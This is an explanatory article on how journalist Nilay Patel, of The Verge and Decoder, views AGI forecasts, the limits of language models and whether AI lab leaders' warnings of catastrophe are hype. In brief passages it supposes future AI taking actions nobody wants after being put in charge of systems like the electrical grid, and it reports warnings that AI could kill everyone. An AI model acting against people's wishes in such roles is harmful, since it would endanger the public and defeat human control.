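# Nilay Patel on AGI claims and the AI safety warnings of lab leaders

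## Who is Nilay Patel, and how can his views be read from his shows?

Nilay Patel is an American journalist and the editor-in-chief of The Verge, a technology news site. He hosts Decoder, an interview podcast on which chief executives explain how they run their companies, and co-hosts The Vergecast, a weekly discussion of technology news. Since 2023 he has questioned several leaders of the top AI companies. Some of these lab leaders say that machines as able as humans are close, that such machines could cause a catastrophe, and that governments should regulate the companies building them. Patel is skeptical of much of this, but it takes some work to find out how skeptical he is, and of which claims, because much of what he has said on the subject was in the form of questions.

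Five terms come up again and again in these arguments:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Companies define it differently, so two executives who both call AGI near may be predicting different things.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in most fields.
- Existential risk, where AI is concerned, is the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it.
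- AI safety is work to keep AI from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which is making a model pursue the goals its makers intend.
- Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for new rivals.

### The Verge and the two podcasts

Patel trained as a lawyer before becoming a technology journalist at Engadget, a gadget blog. In *Hank Green makes Nilay Patel explain why websites have a future*, Patel (2024) remembers competing fiercely there with the writers of Gizmodo, who later became friends. The Verge lists him among the thirteen members of the editorial team that founded it in 2011. In early 2024, he said it had a staff of about 50. He says the site is about how technology makes people feel, and also calls it "a very emotional website about cellphones".

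The best known of Decoder's three formats is the long interview with an executive. In a run of 25 episodes from early 2025 in the feed of The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, twelve are interviews with company executives, each 59 to 70 minutes long. Most of the others are shorter explainers, in which Patel talks through a subject with a reporter or another expert. Many of these are about legal subjects, such as the breakup of Google, a federal bill against deepfakes, and the First Amendment record of the Federal Communications Commission. In an explainer from August 2026, The Verge's *The left and right agree on one thing*, Patel interviewed Gaby Del Valle, one of his policy reporters, about protests against data centers.

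Patel occasionally delivers an essay to the camera instead of interviewing a guest. Listeners call these essays rants, but *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026) reports that he considers them columns. Ten years ago he would have only written them, but he thinks a written column no longer has much effect unless its author also reads it out on video. He said their purpose is to turn everything he hears in reporting and interviews into ideas that an audience can grapple with.

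Patel states his own views more freely on The Vergecast, where he is talking with colleagues and has no executive to draw out. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects Patel's remarks on his weblog, quotes a July 2026 episode on camera glasses. Patel reasoned that such glasses must film everything the wearer sees and send the video to a remote server, and said there is "an incredible argument" for not making them at all. On Decoder, he would more likely have put the same thought to a guest as a question.

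### How he interviews

Patel usually asks executives on Decoder how their company is structured and how they make decisions. When the YouTuber Hank Green guest-hosted the show in 2024 and interviewed Patel, they were joking about those questions within the first minute or so. Patel's own answer included something an org chart would not show. The Verge has desks for topics, such as policy and transportation, and teams for formats, such as news and features, but he told Green that the real organizing principle is cadence. News writers work in 20-minute increments, a longer report takes a day or a couple of days, and a feature might take a year.

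Patel explained why he asks guests the same questions in the December 2025 mailbag episode of Decoder (2025). The repetition lets him learn something over time, and listeners know what to expect. It is often revealing when a guest cannot say clearly how the company makes decisions.

After asking about the company, Patel asks about the product and what it does for the people who use it. The Verge was founded on an interest in that question, and he has also stated it as his own standard. In a November 2026 Vergecast that Willison quotes, he said the AI industry would stay in trouble with the public until anyone could see, without an advertising campaign, that its products make life better.

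The method has a weakness when the guest runs an AI lab. It involves judging a company by its management and current products, while a prediction of AGI is about what the company may build later. An executive whose company is badly organized and sells a dull product could still be right about the danger.

Some of Patel's interviews turn into confrontations. In March 2026 he interviewed the chief executive of Superhuman, the company behind the AI writing assistant Grammarly, and The Verge published the result as "Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me". Later that year he answered listeners about his confrontational interviews in The Verge's *How to win — or lose — Decoder*, and the producers linked the Superhuman interview in the notes. On June 4, 2026, at the start of a friendly interview with the New York Times reporter Ryan Mac, Patel (2026) joked that he would now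 ask Mac "to answer for your crimes", since that is what the Decoder audience really wants. Some of the confrontational tone of his questions is probably part of the show's style and would be there whatever he believed.

### What counts as evidence of his views

Evidence of what Patel thinks comes from his own assertions, the questions he asks guests, episode titles and introductions, and statements by his colleagues.

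Patel's assertions are the strongest evidence of his views, especially those in his solo essays, which he prepares and his staff edit. He also makes assertions on the Vergecast, but he makes them in conversation and tends to overstate. In the November 2026 episode he said that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, "aren't real". In the same sentence he added that people might not be using them in the way anyone wants yet, which seems to concede that they exist. He also exaggerates for fun. He has called The Verge the last website on earth, and when Green asked him to explain, he said that this was 50 percent a joke. A slogan of his should count as his position only if he has also made the point more carefully.

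The dates of his statements also matter, because his views can change. He told listeners that he made his "software brain" essay in April 2026 because the hype about AI ignored how hard it is to verify work outside software. In the mailbag that Roush excerpted in September, he said the line between software and other work was "getting a little blurry".

Questions are weaker evidence of Patel's views. A question shows what he thinks a guest should be able to answer, and it can come from any side of an argument, including the side he rejects. For example, in 2022 Patel wrote that buying Twitter would ruin Elon Musk's reputation and might badly damage his other companies. Introducing his interview with Mac, he said that new financial filings let everyone see how right that prediction was. But during the interview he said one could argue that the billions Musk lost on Twitter were a worthwhile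 investment because they led to a trillion-dollar stock offering for SpaceX. Anyone who read only that line would think Patel was defending the purchase, when he was testing his own published thesis.

A hostile question to an AI executive does not by itself show that Patel believes the accusation in it. The question is stronger evidence of his views when he asks it of guest after guest or introduces it with a flat statement. While interviewing Mac, he also asserted that Musk had "destroyed the business by every metric we can see".

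Titles are weak evidence of Patel's views, since an editor or producer may have written them. "The people do not yearn for automation", the title of the software brain essay, can be attributed to him because he uses those words in the essay itself. "The left and right agree on one thing: no data centers" is broader than what Patel says in the introduction below it, where he describes a growing backlash, a protest by a conservative group, and one Florida county that halted data center construction for a year. An introduction that Patel speaks in the first person is as good evidence of his views as anything else he asserts, but he does not speak all of them. In *‘All chaos and panic’*, Cox and Statt (2025), the show's senior producers, introduced the December 2025 mailbag themselves. They mention guest hosts who had filled in during Patel's parental leave that year, so an episode of Decoder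 may not include him at all.

Statements by colleagues are the weakest evidence of Patel's views. As editor-in-chief, he is responsible for what The Verge publishes, but he need not agree with it or share his reporters' opinions of AI companies. Colleagues and guests are useful mainly as witnesses to what he has said. For example, Green says in his introduction that Patel flatly rejected Green's belief that audiences now prefer individuals to brands, and the transcript confirms this.

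These episodes bear most directly on AGI, catastrophe and regulation:

- July 2023, Decoder: interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind
- April 23, 2026, Decoder: the software brain essay, Patel, in *The people do not yearn for automation*
- June 2026, Decoder: interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI
- September 2026: a further interview with Suleyman
- November 2026, The Vergecast: the discussion of AI and the US midterm elections from which Willison quotes

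### Money from AI companies

On May 29, 2024, Vox Media, which then owned The Verge, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) lists The Verge among the publications covered. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), the multi-year deal lets OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archives. OpenAI may also use current articles to answer ChatGPT users, with citations and links. In return, Vox Media could build OpenAI's technology into its advertising and shopping tools. The companies did not disclose a price, though Axios thought it safe to assume that the deal involved payment. The Verge's report on the deal mentioned an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, a far larger publisher.

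The Verge's newsroom and Vox Media did not obviously agree about OpenAI. Five days before Vox Media's deal with OpenAI was announced, Willison recorded Patel's complaint that ChatGPT had made up a summary of one of his articles when he gave it the link. Willison found that this happened because The Verge was blocking ChatGPT's browsing tool. The Atlantic had signed with OpenAI on the same day as Vox Media, and that July Patel had its chief executive on Decoder to explain the decision.

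The owners have since changed. Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of New York Magazine, Vox and the Vox Media Podcast Network in July 2026 and kept the name Vox Media for them. Knapp (2026), in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, reported on June 18 that Penske Media, which publishes Variety and Rolling Stone, had acquired The Verge, Eater, SB Nation and others. Penske called the deal an agreement to acquire. Penske was already Vox Media's largest shareholder, and it put The Verge into a new subsidiary, PMX, in which the other Vox Media shareholders keep a minority stake.

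Penske's announcement doesn't mention the OpenAI license, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still has rights to The Verge's new articles, or whether The Verge's current owner receives any payment for them. Decoder's 2026 credits list The Verge as its producer and the Vox Media Podcast Network as its network, but the two now have different owners.

AI companies also advertise on the show. The software brain essay argues that ordinary people do not want their lives automated. The episode that featured it opened with a commercial for Hostinger, a web hosting company, which invited listeners to automate tedious tasks with AI agents.

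Under The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, as of December 2025, discussions with advertisers happen outside the newsroom and do not affect coverage. Staff may not buy stock in technology companies or take paid or unpaid roles at companies they are likely to cover. Guests cannot see or approve questions in advance. These rules address personal gain and pressure from sponsors. They cannot remove the publisher's own interest in a license fee, but Patel's remarks on The Vergecast would be hard to explain if that fee had softened him toward OpenAI's industry.

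A bias in the other direction is at least as plausible. Chatbots that answer questions in place of websites threaten a publisher that depends on visits to its own pages. Patel openly wants those visits, and in July 2025 he wrote that he never intends to rely on someone else's distribution again. He also had a personal grievance against Superhuman, which the episode's title disclosed.

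## Does Patel accept the claim that AGI is near?

Patel doubts that AGI is near, but he does not seem to have given a date or probability of his own. The closest he has come is saying flatly, in late 2025, that the technology behind today's chatbots will not lead to AGI. Many of his other doubts could be justified even if AGI arrived next year, because they are about related questions, such as what executives mean by AGI or whether ordinary people want what the industry is building.

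### What AGI is supposed to mean

In Decoder's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, a December 2025 interview, Patel brought up Microsoft's press release about its revised contract with OpenAI. Some of the contract's terms would expire once OpenAI declared it had reached AGI. Patel called it the most remarkable press release he had ever read, because "no one can even define this term" and two of the richest companies in the world had tied a contract to it anyway.

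The Vergecast had covered a related problem a year earlier. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said for years that AGI would fundamentally reshape society. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he said that it was coming very soon and would matter much less than people expected. The show notes for The Verge's *AGI is coming and nobody cares* called this an about-face and accused the industry of moving the goalposts. The complaint is fair, since a company can claim AGI is near by lowering the standard for what counts as AGI, but the notes are weak evidence of Patel's own view.

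By June 2026, when Patel interviewed Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, executives were using even bigger words. Patel had recently heard Demis Hassabis, whom he interviewed back in 2023, tell Google's developer conference that we are in "the foothills of the singularity". In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he asked Suleyman whether AGI, superintelligence and the singularity were all the same thing. He also told Suleyman, "You're saying superintelligence is here." Suleyman objected that he had only said it was coming, although a few minutes earlier he had put it "just around the corner". At the end of the interview Patel asked for a tight definition of each term, and Suleyman gave him these:

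- AGI is an AI that is as good as most people at most things.
- A superintelligence does far better than people at many tasks and can discover new knowledge by itself.
- The singularity is the point at which a superintelligence improves itself at an ever faster rate, without limit.

Suleyman thought the singularity was decades away and called the idea "a little bit too wacky for my taste", so he could sound like an optimist or a skeptic depending on which term Patel asked about.

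Others in the industry give different dates for these milestones. Hale (2026) reported in "We crossed that about 3 months ago" that the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AGI has already arrived. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which is critical of the industry, said in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) that Altman declared in August that we are already in the singularity. That would place it decades earlier than Suleyman does.

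Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is even harsher about the vocabulary than Patel. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he called AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless" terms that sound like marketing, and said he never uses them in public. But he also called himself one of the most bullish people on how fast AI will improve. Without using either term, he predicted that a better model would keep arriving every few months, with perhaps a 20 or 25 percent chance that progress would stop within two years. Patel's complaint about definitions is therefore compatible with very fast progress, though it is a good reason to ask executives exactly what they are predicting.

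### Whether language models can get there

Patel's strongest claim is that he does not think large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reach AGI. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told him on Decoder that he put the odds of currently known technologies reaching AGI at 0 to 1 percent. Krishna thinks researchers would have to combine LLMs with some store of hard knowledge, and is not sure even that would work. Patel said he was "on the same path". He had looked at what LLMs could do, and at their need for training data that might not exist, and concluded "I don't think LLMs can do it", though he did not adopt Krishna's number.

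He gave more of his reasoning the same month, in The Vergecast's *It's code red for ChatGPT* (2025). Patel had asked a Decoder guest, an education professor, to suggest someone who knew about the science of intelligence. The professor suggested Benjamin Riley, who wrote the essay "Large language mistake" for The Verge at Patel's request. According to Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, Riley argues from neuroscience that human thinking is largely independent of language, and that people who have lost their language can still reason. He concludes that there is little reason to expect better models of language to turn into intelligence. Patel put his own view as "The computers don't know anything."

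Patel had recently talked to ChatGPT about the cost of a transmission service for his ten-year-old car, and it offered to find him a cheaper garage nearby. It came back with a place in Canada and a price in Canadian dollars. He thought ChatGPT knew which words to produce but not what they meant, and that an agent sent to buy shoes would fail for the same reason.

However, Riley's evidence shows only that human brains can think without language. It leaves open whether a machine trained mostly on language can learn to reason. In a passage the hosts read out, Riley also wrote that LLMs have no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with their data, and so no reason to make great scientific leaps. He predicted that the most obvious outcome would be a "common sense repository".

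That prediction held for about a year. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Whatever Patel means by "know", a system that supposedly knows nothing helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable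 to prove for more than 160 years.

The proof also exposes a problem with Suleyman's definitions. He treats discovering new knowledge as a sign of superintelligence, which is supposed to come after AGI, but Patel and many others would still deny that AI is as good as most people at most things.

By June 2026, even before the proof, Patel was expressing his doubt more cautiously. He told Suleyman he had "a lot of open questions" about whether LLMs were the path to AGI. He still said that LLMs don't know anything, and added that even Microsoft's researchers were pointing this out. Suleyman partly agreed, saying the field probably needed a couple more big breakthroughs, but he did not expect progress to slow in the meantime. He thought another thousandfold increase in computing power would take LLMs a very long way over three years, and that only full superintelligence might need something else.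 He also said that LLMs clearly do hold knowledge, in a compressed form that is looser and more flexible than a database, and that they are learning to use ordinary software.

Suleyman's answer exposes a gap in Patel's argument. AGI could be near even if LLMs alone cannot reach it, because researchers might soon find what is missing. The Vergecast hosts had played a clip of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying the age of scaling was over and the field was back in an age of research, and they took this as support for their doubts. But Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company that aims to build superintelligence, so he presumably expects the research to succeed.

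Patel also distrusts confident forecasts because the industry needs them to be true. "Absent AGI, this spend might not be worth it," he told Krishna. Krishna agreed, estimating that filling a one-gigawatt data center costs about $80 billion. Companies chasing AGI had announced around 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion and require roughly $800 billion in profit just to pay the interest. Krishna has a stake in the question, since IBM sells AI to businesses and is betting on quantum computers. His figures show how badly the companies need AGI, but they don't measure how likely the companies are to get it.

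### From code to law

AI has improved especially quickly at programming, and executives often treat this as a preview of what will happen elsewhere. Patel, a former lawyer, thinks the comparison "falls apart very quickly". Spelled out, the argument he put to Suleyman on Decoder goes like this:

1. A computer can check code cheaply and at once, because the program either runs or fails.
2. This makes it easy to measure how good a model is at coding, and to train it to do better.
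3. Nobody can check legal writing that way. A judge has to read it, and a judge can send people who get it wrong to jail.
4. Fast progress in code is therefore poor evidence of fast progress in law, or in any other work that only a person can assess.

AGI would have to handle law as well as code, so if Patel is right, even a superb coding model does not show that AGI is close.

Suleyman had already explained why he was generally optimistic. Over about 15 years, he said, developers had applied a trillion times more computation to essentially the same architecture, and it had worked for audio, images, text and code. He expected more computing power to bring the same steady gains in other kinds of work. He also denied that code is as easy to check as Patel supposed. A program may run but still be hard to extend, or may not be the app the customer wanted. Judging these qualities takes taste and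 commercial sense, so models already have to learn from more than whether the code crashes.

Suleyman's other example was conversation, where he said chatbots had reached "basically human-level performance" even though it also has no automatic check. Patel interrupted to ask how he measured that. Suleyman said it was by most people's measures, and Patel replied, "I would disagree with almost all of this, but those are my measures."

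Suleyman then offered his own measure, saying that his AI assistant writes him a better daily briefing from his messages and documents than his chief of staff can. He added that millions of people use chatbots for emotional support and advice. Patel answered that summarizing email and helping someone through a crisis are different kinds of intelligence, even in people. He said he knows people who are very good at making lists and very bad at emotional support. Suleyman then fell back on a much broader definition, in which a chat succeeds if the user goes back and forth a few times and gets something useful. He said hundreds of millions of people have that experience every day.

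Patel had the better argument in this exchange. High usage suggests that people find chatbots helpful, but a claim of human-level performance requires a comparison with humans, and Suleyman offered only one, with his chief of staff. Suleyman's point about code is stronger, and Patel did not answer it.

Patel also pressed Suleyman on a forecast. Four months earlier, Suleyman had told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people within 12 to 18 months. Patel took this to mean that their jobs would disappear. Suleyman objected, correctly, that he had said tasks, not jobs. But when Patel asked whether being a lawyer would still look totally different within that time, Suleyman did not stand by the date and said it might take a few years, a decade or 20 years.

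The Riemann proof does not settle this dispute, because a computer can check a proof in Lean much as it can run a program. If anything, the proof shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked automatically. Amodei conceded in 2025 that models had made less progress on subjective tasks than on math and code, though he called this a temporary obstacle. More recent evidence favors his view. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Patel had begun to soften his position in September, when he told listeners that the line between software and other work was blurring.

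### What "software brain" implies for AGI

In his April 2026 essay, Patel defined "software brain" as the habit of seeing the whole world as databases that people can control with code. He says this habit is powerful and that people built many successful companies with it, such as Zillow, a database of houses, and Uber, a database of cars and riders. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that whoever controls the database controls the world. Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team, DOGE, began by seizing databases, then found that they did not match reality.

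Law is Patel's main example of the same mistake. Nobody can feed in the facts and the statutes and reliably predict what a court will decide, even though law resembles code in some ways. Lawyers also use formal language to make things happen, and they reuse precedents much as engineers reuse software libraries. Patel thinks the legal system requires this ambiguity. He recalls a Decoder guest, the former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, who proposed fully automated arbitration, arguing that people would accept even a worse outcome if they felt heard. Patel calls the idea "pure software brain", though he says he doesn't know whether it would work.

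Most of the essay, however, is about why people dislike AI. Patel cites a Gallup poll in which 18 percent of Gen Z respondents felt hopeful about AI, down from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quoted the polling when he recommended the essay. Patel thinks people dislike AI because it becomes more useful the more of their lives they record for it, and most do not want to turn themselves into a database. He has automated the lights, shades and climate controls in his house, but Apple, Google and Amazon have failed for over a decade to interest regular people in doing the same.

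Patel never mentions AGI in the essay, but his argument is relevant to AGI claims because companies usually define AGI by the tasks it can do. If Patel is right that much of life is not a series of tasks, an AI could meet such a definition and still leave most people unimpressed. For example, an AI might draft contracts as well as any lawyer while every client still preferred a human. This affects how much AGI would matter to people, but has little bearing on whether companies can build it.

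One line in the essay, "the entire human experience cannot be captured in a database", does sound like a limit on capability. But an AI would not need all of human experience to match people at most mental work, much of which already happens on computers. Patel concedes this for business, saying that any repetitive process that looks like code talking to a database is "up for grabs".

Patel and Amodei partly agree about public opinion. Patel insists that AI does not have a marketing problem, because people are reacting to products they have used. In August 2026, Amodei likewise rejected a glitzy marketing campaign and said that actually curing cancer would work (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Amodei attributes the public's hostility to a distrust of companies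 and governments that goes back decades, while Patel mostly blames the products, but neither explanation gives any reason to think that AI will stop improving.

### Whether agents are real

Patel was most dismissive in a November 2026 episode of the Vergecast, where he said that AI agents "aren't real". In the passage that Willison quotes, he said companies cannot tell people to put up with the whine of a data center in exchange for AI search summaries and funny deepfakes, and added, "It just isn't worth it to anyone." He said that the companies were spending more on these products than they earned, that the costs were too high, and that "the benefits are not real".

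Taken literally, the remark about agents is wrong. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In November 2026, two weeks after Patel's remarks, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, and models still fail half the time on tasks at the limit of their time horizon. But an agent that can often finish work that would take a skilled person more than three working days is real.

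Patel may have been thinking of agents for ordinary consumers. On The Vergecast in December 2025, he said a colleague had tested the AI browsers then available and found that none could buy a pair of shoes. That was a reasonable complaint about those products, but it was 11 months old when he said agents weren't real.

Patel's November claim about benefits went further than his calmer statements. In the software brain essay, he wrote of "real value in introducing AI to business". In June, he told Suleyman that AI was about as close to product-market fit in business as a technology changing so fast could get. When Suleyman said that billions of people also get value from chatbots, Patel replied that his argument was "not that there's no value" but that the exchange was not clearly worth it to the public. That position is much easier to defend than his November claim.

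Even in programming, where the benefits should be easiest to find, their size is uncertain. Krishna told Patel that a 6,000-person team at IBM had become 45 percent more productive within four months of adopting an AI coding tool. Patel said he kept hearing the opposite from readers. IBM had built the tool itself, so an outside measurement is more useful. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The extra releases are evidence against Patel's flat statement that the benefits are not real. But downloads did not rise to match, so it is unclear how much of the extra software anyone wanted.

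## Does Patel think that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them?

Patel seems to suspect that they do, but he has mostly raised the idea in questions. His most direct statement came on October 24, 2024, when he told a colleague, as part of a question, that the business pressures on AI companies produce "a lot of anxiety", which comes out as "oops, we might destroy the world if we succeed". He does not appear to have said flatly that the companies invent or exaggerate dangers to make money.

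### The extinction statement

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". The signatories wanted the world to treat that risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and two of the most cited AI researchers alive, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

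When Hassabis came on Decoder that July, Patel introduced the interview, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, by calling the statement "pretty chill". He asked whether extinction was "the real risk right now" or perhaps a distraction from more tangible problems, such as AI replacing creative workers. He also brought up the low-paid workers in countries like Kenya and India who label data to train AI systems, whom The Verge had just covered in a long feature.

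Patel asked his listeners whether the warnings were a distraction. With Hassabis, he took up labor and extinction separately. Hollywood writers were on strike, in part to stop studios from having ChatGPT write scripts, and Patel said he thought that was appropriate. He asked whether it was right to have people teach a computer about the world so that it could later displace other people. Hassabis replied that DeepMind was careful to pay living wages, that AI systems might eventually do much of the rating themselves, and that human raters make the systems safer and more useful. He did not mention the people who might be displaced.

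Patel asked Hassabis how he could sign a warning about extinction while running a business that had to win in the market. Hassabis called this "a creative tension". He said he did not think extinction was likely and that "we are nowhere near that now". But he said people should use the next five or ten years to study the risk and design better tests, instead of starting just before the danger arrives.

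That answers half of Patel's question well. A danger can be years away and still need work today, especially since Hassabis had also said he would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. But the answer does not settle whether talk of extinction was drawing attention away from the writers and the data labelers, which Patel had asked his listeners to consider.

Even in 2023, Patel did not treat every worry about future AI as a distraction. He raised one himself, telling Hassabis that when engineers connect several systems, behavior that nobody predicted tends to appear, and that there is no rigorous way to test for it. Hassabis agreed.

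### The "digital god" episode

By late 2024 the lab leaders sounded more cheerful. Altman had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Dario Amodei had published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay on how powerful AI could cure diseases, speed up science and spread democracy. Patel discussed both with Kylie Robison, then The Verge's senior AI reporter, in the site's *The AI arms race to build digital god* (2024).

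Patel called Anthropic "the original OpenAI defection story". Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI in 2021, worried about its commercial direction and approach to safety, to build a safer, slower company. The New York Times later called Anthropic the "white-hot center of AI doomerism". Patel said Anthropic had since taken billions of dollars, mostly from Amazon, and joined the race like everyone else. He joked that OpenAI's board had overthrown Altman "for 25 minutes" because it did not trust him. (Altman was out for several days in November 2023.) Researchers kept leaving OpenAI to start companies they said would be safer, and Patel wanted to know how anyone measured that, or whether people just took the companies' word for it.

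Patel's most pointed question was whether Amodei's optimism was "just more hype" to attract investors or researchers. He was not asking about warnings of catastrophe. Robison thought the essay's timing had a lot to do with money, since Anthropic was reportedly seeking funding at a $40 billion valuation and OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion. But she also said that "a dystopia is harder to sell". If she was right, Anthropic's years of gloomy talk had been bad for fundraising. Patel asked whether it was really as cynical as that, and she said no, because she thought Altman and Amodei believed what they were saying.

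Patel made his remark about anxiety later in the episode, after listing the pressures on the companies. They had to sell products at scale, they were fighting over a small pool of researchers, and the cloud providers paying their bills might build their own models. He suggested that these worries were coming out as talk of destroying the world. Taken literally, he was describing nervous executives, not a sales strategy. Robison replied more harshly, calling it ludicrous to think that executives' essays were not tactical.

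Patel had shown similar impatience when he introduced Mike Krieger, the new chief product officer of Anthropic, on Decoder (2024). Patel wondered why Krieger had joined an industry that had attracted so much money and produced so little for consumers. He wanted to know what the point of it was, and which future products would make "all the AI turmoil" worth it. By that standard, neither Anthropic's fears nor its hopes could justify the company.

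In April 2026, Patel came closer to saying that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he interviewed Farrow, who had just published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Patel complained of "endless conversation" about what AI might be able to do and how dangerous it might be. He said that when his reviewers check whether a product does what it is supposed to do today, "in many, many cases, the answer is no." He connected this to Silicon Valley's hype culture. Patel himself was treating talk of danger as a kind of hype, but he still did not say that anyone was warning of danger in order to profit from it.

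### Three different claims

People who call the warnings hype may mean any of these:

1. The warnings benefit the companies.
2. The companies issue the warnings because of that benefit.
3. The warnings are false.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. If Anthropic's founders sincerely fear AI, their warnings will still attract researchers who share the fear, so the company can benefit without having planned to. And an executive who warns of extinction only to impress investors might still be right about the danger.

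Patel's remark about anxiety is about how business pressure affects what executives say. It does not imply that they calculate the effect. He has mostly asked questions about their motives, though he did tell Robison that his instinctive answer to whether reporters should trust these executives was no. Distrusting a speaker is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the speaker is wrong.

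Patel comes closest to suggesting that the warnings are false in his complaint to Farrow. But the warnings are mostly about future systems, and a disappointing chatbot is weak evidence about those. In the "digital god" episode, Patel distinguished the problem of chatbots producing racist pictures from "the bigger problem" of AI taking actions nobody wants after people have put it in charge of something like the electrical grid. He sounded more worried than disbelieving when he said the industry did not seem able to solve the smaller problem and asked how on earth it would solve the bigger one.

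### What the companies gain

The best recent example for Patel's side is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release to the public in the spring of 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous. Anthropic instead shared it with a small group of companies so they could find flaws in their own security. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, endorsed an explanation by Brian Phillips of The Ringer. Phillips pointed out that Ford does not promote a new pickup truck by saying how many more people it will kill. He argued that AI companies need a bigger story because nobody will invest a trillion dollars in a flawed product that makes life slightly easier, while an invention that could end the world sounds like one that will control the future.

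The security researcher Bruce Schneier was also unimpressed, saying in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. His objection matters more than Phillips's argument because he was disputing the facts behind a specific warning. But Mythos made the largest jump in three years on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 AI evaluations. It was not an ordinary model, though Schneier may still have been right about the security skills that worried Anthropic.

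The warnings did not scare investors away. By September 2026, after years of them, Anthropic was a $965 billion company heading toward what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) by Casey Newton, a former Verge editor who writes the newsletter Platformer. Investors may have backed the company in spite of the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report in The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of doom.

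Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears of AI, which also counts against the idea that fear is good for business in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he feared they might give lawmakers the wrong impression of companies like Facebook.

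This is strong evidence against the idea that Big Tech made up the story of extinction. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young and needed to attract money and researchers. Nadella and Zuckerberg already had both. Patel told Robison that nobody was choosing an AI system because it was safer, so if the warnings do help the labs, they probably help with investors and recruits rather than customers.

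### Whether they mean it

Altman's statements are the best evidence for a cynical reading. In February 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. One of the essays that Patel and Robison discussed, which he published in September 2024, didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside he named was disruption to the labor market. A skeptic could say that he used fear to win support for OpenAI when it was a nonprofit devoted to safety, and stopped when the warnings got in the way of making money.

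But Altman wrote the 2015 post before OpenAI existed, and he played down the danger while raising enormous sums. His record is at least as consistent with adjusting his message to his audience as with having found that warnings of catastrophe are good for business. Farrow and his co-author interviewed more than a hundred people for their article, and Farrow told Patel that a significant majority were concerned about Altman's honesty. That makes Altman's reassurances as hard to rely on as his warnings.

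Farrow struggled to explain how people could say that AI "could literally kill us all" and then fall silent when speaking up threatened their own position. Patel could fairly treat that behavior as evidence that they were insincere. But Farrow also said that some of the risks were already becoming real and that people were right to warn about them.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up money to say this and no longer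 had a stake in Anthropic's valuation.

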